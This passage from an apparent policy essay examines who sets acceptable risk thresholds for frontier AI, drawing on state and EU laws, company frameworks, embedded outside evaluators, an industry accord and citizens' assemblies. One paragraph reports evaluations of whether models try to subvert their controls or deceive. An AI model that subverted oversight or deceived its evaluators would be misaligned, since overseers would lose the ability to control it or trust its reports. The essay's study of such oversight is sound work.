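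Wagner cites a deeper objection from the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that science and policy can't be separated and that rigidly trying to separate them is unwise. The dioxin slides support Jasanoff, since nobody could label every decision a pathologist makes about a doubtful cell. But rough labels would still identify the biggest choices. In the perchloroethylene assessment, an agency could easily have labelled the three questions that accounted for a 35,000-fold range in the estimated risk.

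Congress has not passed the amendment, so nobody knows how well judges would do the job. Wagner also suggested a cheaper reform that a president could order without Congress. An agency would publish two limits, one using the most cautious plausible assumption at every step and the other using the least cautious, along with what each would cost. For the hypothetical chemical whose assessors disagreed about low doses, it would have to publish limits of 0.001 and 0.1 units. Readers would learn that policy choices could change the limit a hundredfold, but not where in the calculation the agency had made those choices.

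Wagner considered two ways of taking the choice away from the agency. A committee of scientists, officials and interested groups could set the limit, with no right of appeal to the courts. This would be quick, but the public would lose its say once the members were chosen. Or Congress could make the policy choices itself, as democratic theory would suggest. Wagner doubted that Congress would be any more candid than the agency. It had waited a decade for scientists to measure the damage from acid rain, and then ordered a cut of 10 million tons in sulphur emissions, a figure that she says had no basis in science.

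### What the AI laws leave to the company

A law can set the acceptable level of risk, as HSE and the American nuclear regulator did by publishing numbers. Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate how a company decides.

California's SB 53 comes closest to setting a numerical limit on risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The state has therefore decided how severe a harm must be before the law applies, but not how likely such a harm is allowed to be. A company that published its framework and followed it could comply whether it accepted a 1% yearly chance of killing 51 people or a one-in-a-million chance.

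The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The phrase was vague, but a court rather than the company would have had the final say on its meaning. New York dropped the ban when it brought the law closer to California's. The revised law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. Tam's *United States*, a summary of the new requirements for AI developers, describes the audits as checks on compliance. If the invented company promises to add no more than one percentage point of risk and adds 0.6, it passes the audit, even if the hospital administrator objects to that limit.

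The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses acceptable risk more directly. A company that signs it must explain how it will decide whether each major risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels, usually of model ability, leave a safety margin, and hold back the model if the risk is not acceptable. The company writes the criteria, but the European Commission can question them, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law, and in serious cases order a model off the market. European officials can therefore overrule a company's choice, which American officials can't do under the state laws. However, European officials have not published a level of their own for companies to meet.

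The new laws have not yet changed where the thresholds come from. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to them, it said that its own Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

Legislators have a fair reason to start with procedure, because nobody can yet estimate these risks well and a numerical threshold written into a statute this year might look far too strict or lax the next. But a legislature could let a regulator set and revise the threshold, as Britain did for nuclear plants, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it. Tam reports on several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

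### OpenAI's plan for democratic control

OpenAI agrees in principle that companies should not make the final decisions. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, states that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" and that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI development.

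The government would have less power than this suggests. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tests are now voluntary, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings, and explain how it had responded. If the center missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

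OpenAI has a practical argument against letting the center block releases. The center is small and new, and slow reviews could keep useful models from the public for months. There is also a good argument that OpenAI doesn't make. If the same specialists measured the danger and decided how much was acceptable, that decision would still be treated as a technical question, but by a government agency instead of the company.

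But the proposal leaves the developer to set the limit and requires it to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". Congress could keep the center purely as an evaluator and have a separate regulator, answerable to elected officials, decide what counts as appropriate. In the invented example, the center would report 0.6 of a percentage point, and the regulator would decide whether the limit was one point or half a point. The company could then decide everything else about the release.

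### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the access its own risk assessors have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be "publicly accountable" but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

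According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits to METR. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

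OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and talk only to employees OpenAI selects.

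OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they give evaluators less access than the employee-like access Altman had promised.

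### What METR found, and what it could not publish

An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows that evaluators can find things outsiders could not have discovered from published test scores. METR spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, then compared its findings with the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

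They can't fully check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. McCandlish openly called this "a tradeoff", and it was a value judgement that Anthropic made alone.

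METR estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had probably crossed it already. Because the range extends well above and well below two, a cautious reader would agree with her, but someone who wanted proof before acting would not. METR can narrow the range, but Anthropic decided where the threshold lies and what happens when a model crosses it.

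The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators whom the laboratories engage, and who judge against "risk thresholds the labs themselves define", can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

Gyges (2026) flatly argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that some of them, as METR itself had disclosed, have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

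Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's November reports weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. METR also refuses payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. The objection about authority still holds, because a bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers and METR can't.

Evaluators would be more useful if they tested models against a limit that a public body had set. Letting METR write the thresholds would not help, because it has no public mandate either and readers might mistake its preference for a finding.

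### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of protection: a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

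None of the four layers specifies an acceptable level of risk. The auditor is supposed to establish whether the controls work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the document creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they must test. Trump described the arrangement accurately when he told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

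The accord has some practical value. Austin compares the companies' permission to meet and agree on standards to a soft antitrust waiver, but warns that the government could still prosecute any cooperation it disliked, such as an agreement to slow down. The companies could then choose a stricter limit together only if an official approved.

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to call their joint standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight.

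According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies' new body would open by early 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, decide who is qualified to audit them, and define which models count as "frontier" and so need evaluation.

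The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a stockbrokers' organisation that firms selling shares to the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, publishes FINRA's proposed rule changes for comment and can reject them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the commission and then to a court. Brokers supply the expertise, but the commission can overrule their judgement about how much risk customers should bear.

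The AI companies' plan has no such agency, as Austin objected. If the new authority decided that a one-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack was acceptable, the hospital administrator would have nowhere to appeal. According to the Chinese summary, competitors fear that the authority could become a barrier to developers of open models, who may have little part in writing the standards.

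In the companies' defence, they asked for government involvement and did not get it, and a voluntary body can start work while Congress debates. Common tests would also make the companies' results easier to compare. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did that, it could give a federal agency the power to approve the authority's rules, which would make the comparison with FINRA fair.

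### Letting the public help frame the question

The public can be involved before measurement begins. *Understanding Risk* (1996) revised the line that the National Research Council had drawn in 1983 between assessing risks and managing them. It recommended alternating throughout between *analysis*, meaning systematic methods that other experts can check, and *deliberation*, meaning discussion among officials, scientists and the people affected, starting with the decision about what to study.

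In the invented example, the hospital administrator would join the discussion before the engineers chose their 100 programs, and could ask them to include hospital equipment. The engineers would run the tests and report the score. If the score raised a new question, the group could ask for more tests before anyone discussed the limit.

This deliberately brings values into the choice of what to test, which is compatible with keeping them apart from the findings. The administrator can insist that the engineers test hospital equipment without influencing whether the model manages to break into it.

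Deliberation takes time, and organised groups can send people to more meetings than ordinary residents can. The 1996 report recommended matching the effort to the importance of the decision. It also left the final decision with the responsible officials, so the participants' conclusions would not be binding.

### The companies' experiments of 2023

Several AI companies tried consulting the public at about the time they wrote their first safety frameworks. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It also used one clause, which encouraged respect for disability rights, in a model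 it released.

In the same year, OpenAI gave grants to outside teams developing ways to collect public views, and Meta held forums where members of the public discussed AI. These exercises mostly concerned how an AI system should behave towards its users. Anthropic's participants could recommend that a chatbot be balanced, though the company was free to ignore their recommendations. Anthropic did not ask them whether to release the chatbot or how much risk to other people was acceptable.

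Ovadya and colleagues propose six "Democracy Levels" to show how much power a process like this gives people. They illustrate the levels with rules on persuasion by AI. The table shows the levels for the invented company instead, assuming that a representative panel prefers the administrator's limit of half a percentage point.

| Level | What power the panel has | What happens to the limit |
|---|---|---|
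| 0 | There is no panel | The managers keep one percentage point |
| 1 | It informs the managers | They read its advice and may still keep one point |
| 2 | It writes a rule that applies by default | Half a point applies unless the managers use a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Its decision is binding | Half a point applies |
| 4 | A set event starts a binding process automatically | Each new model that meets the condition goes to a panel, whether or not the managers want one |
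| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how panels meet | The managers can't choose the question or cancel the panel |

Anthropic's experiment fits level 1. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company could put its release decisions at level 2. They warn against moving up too quickly, because a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative people could be worse than advice. A company can also abandon a promise to be bound, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. Level 3 would therefore need a contract or law that someone outside the company could enforce.

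### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang want ordinary people to consider the larger question of how fast AI should develop. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies usually consist of people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations.

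Landemore and Tang start from a game called a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that two companies would each gain 4 if both slowed down, that a company that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and that a company that slows down alone gets 0. Slowing down is then the better choice for a company that is more than 75% sure its rival will do the same, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. So the companies need reassurance more than compulsion. Landemore and Tang think this requires evaluators to verify what each company does and a witness whom all sides trust.

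The argument depends on the payoffs. If a company that races against a slower rival gets 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and reassurance will not help. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more to each side than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. A company or government that thinks the danger is small could disagree, and it would then take a law or treaty to restrain it.

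An assembly that represented the whole world would also have no government obliged to carry out its decisions. The Cambridge review board's advice took effect because the city council turned it into law. National assemblies have had mixed results. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some of them, and his government weakened others.
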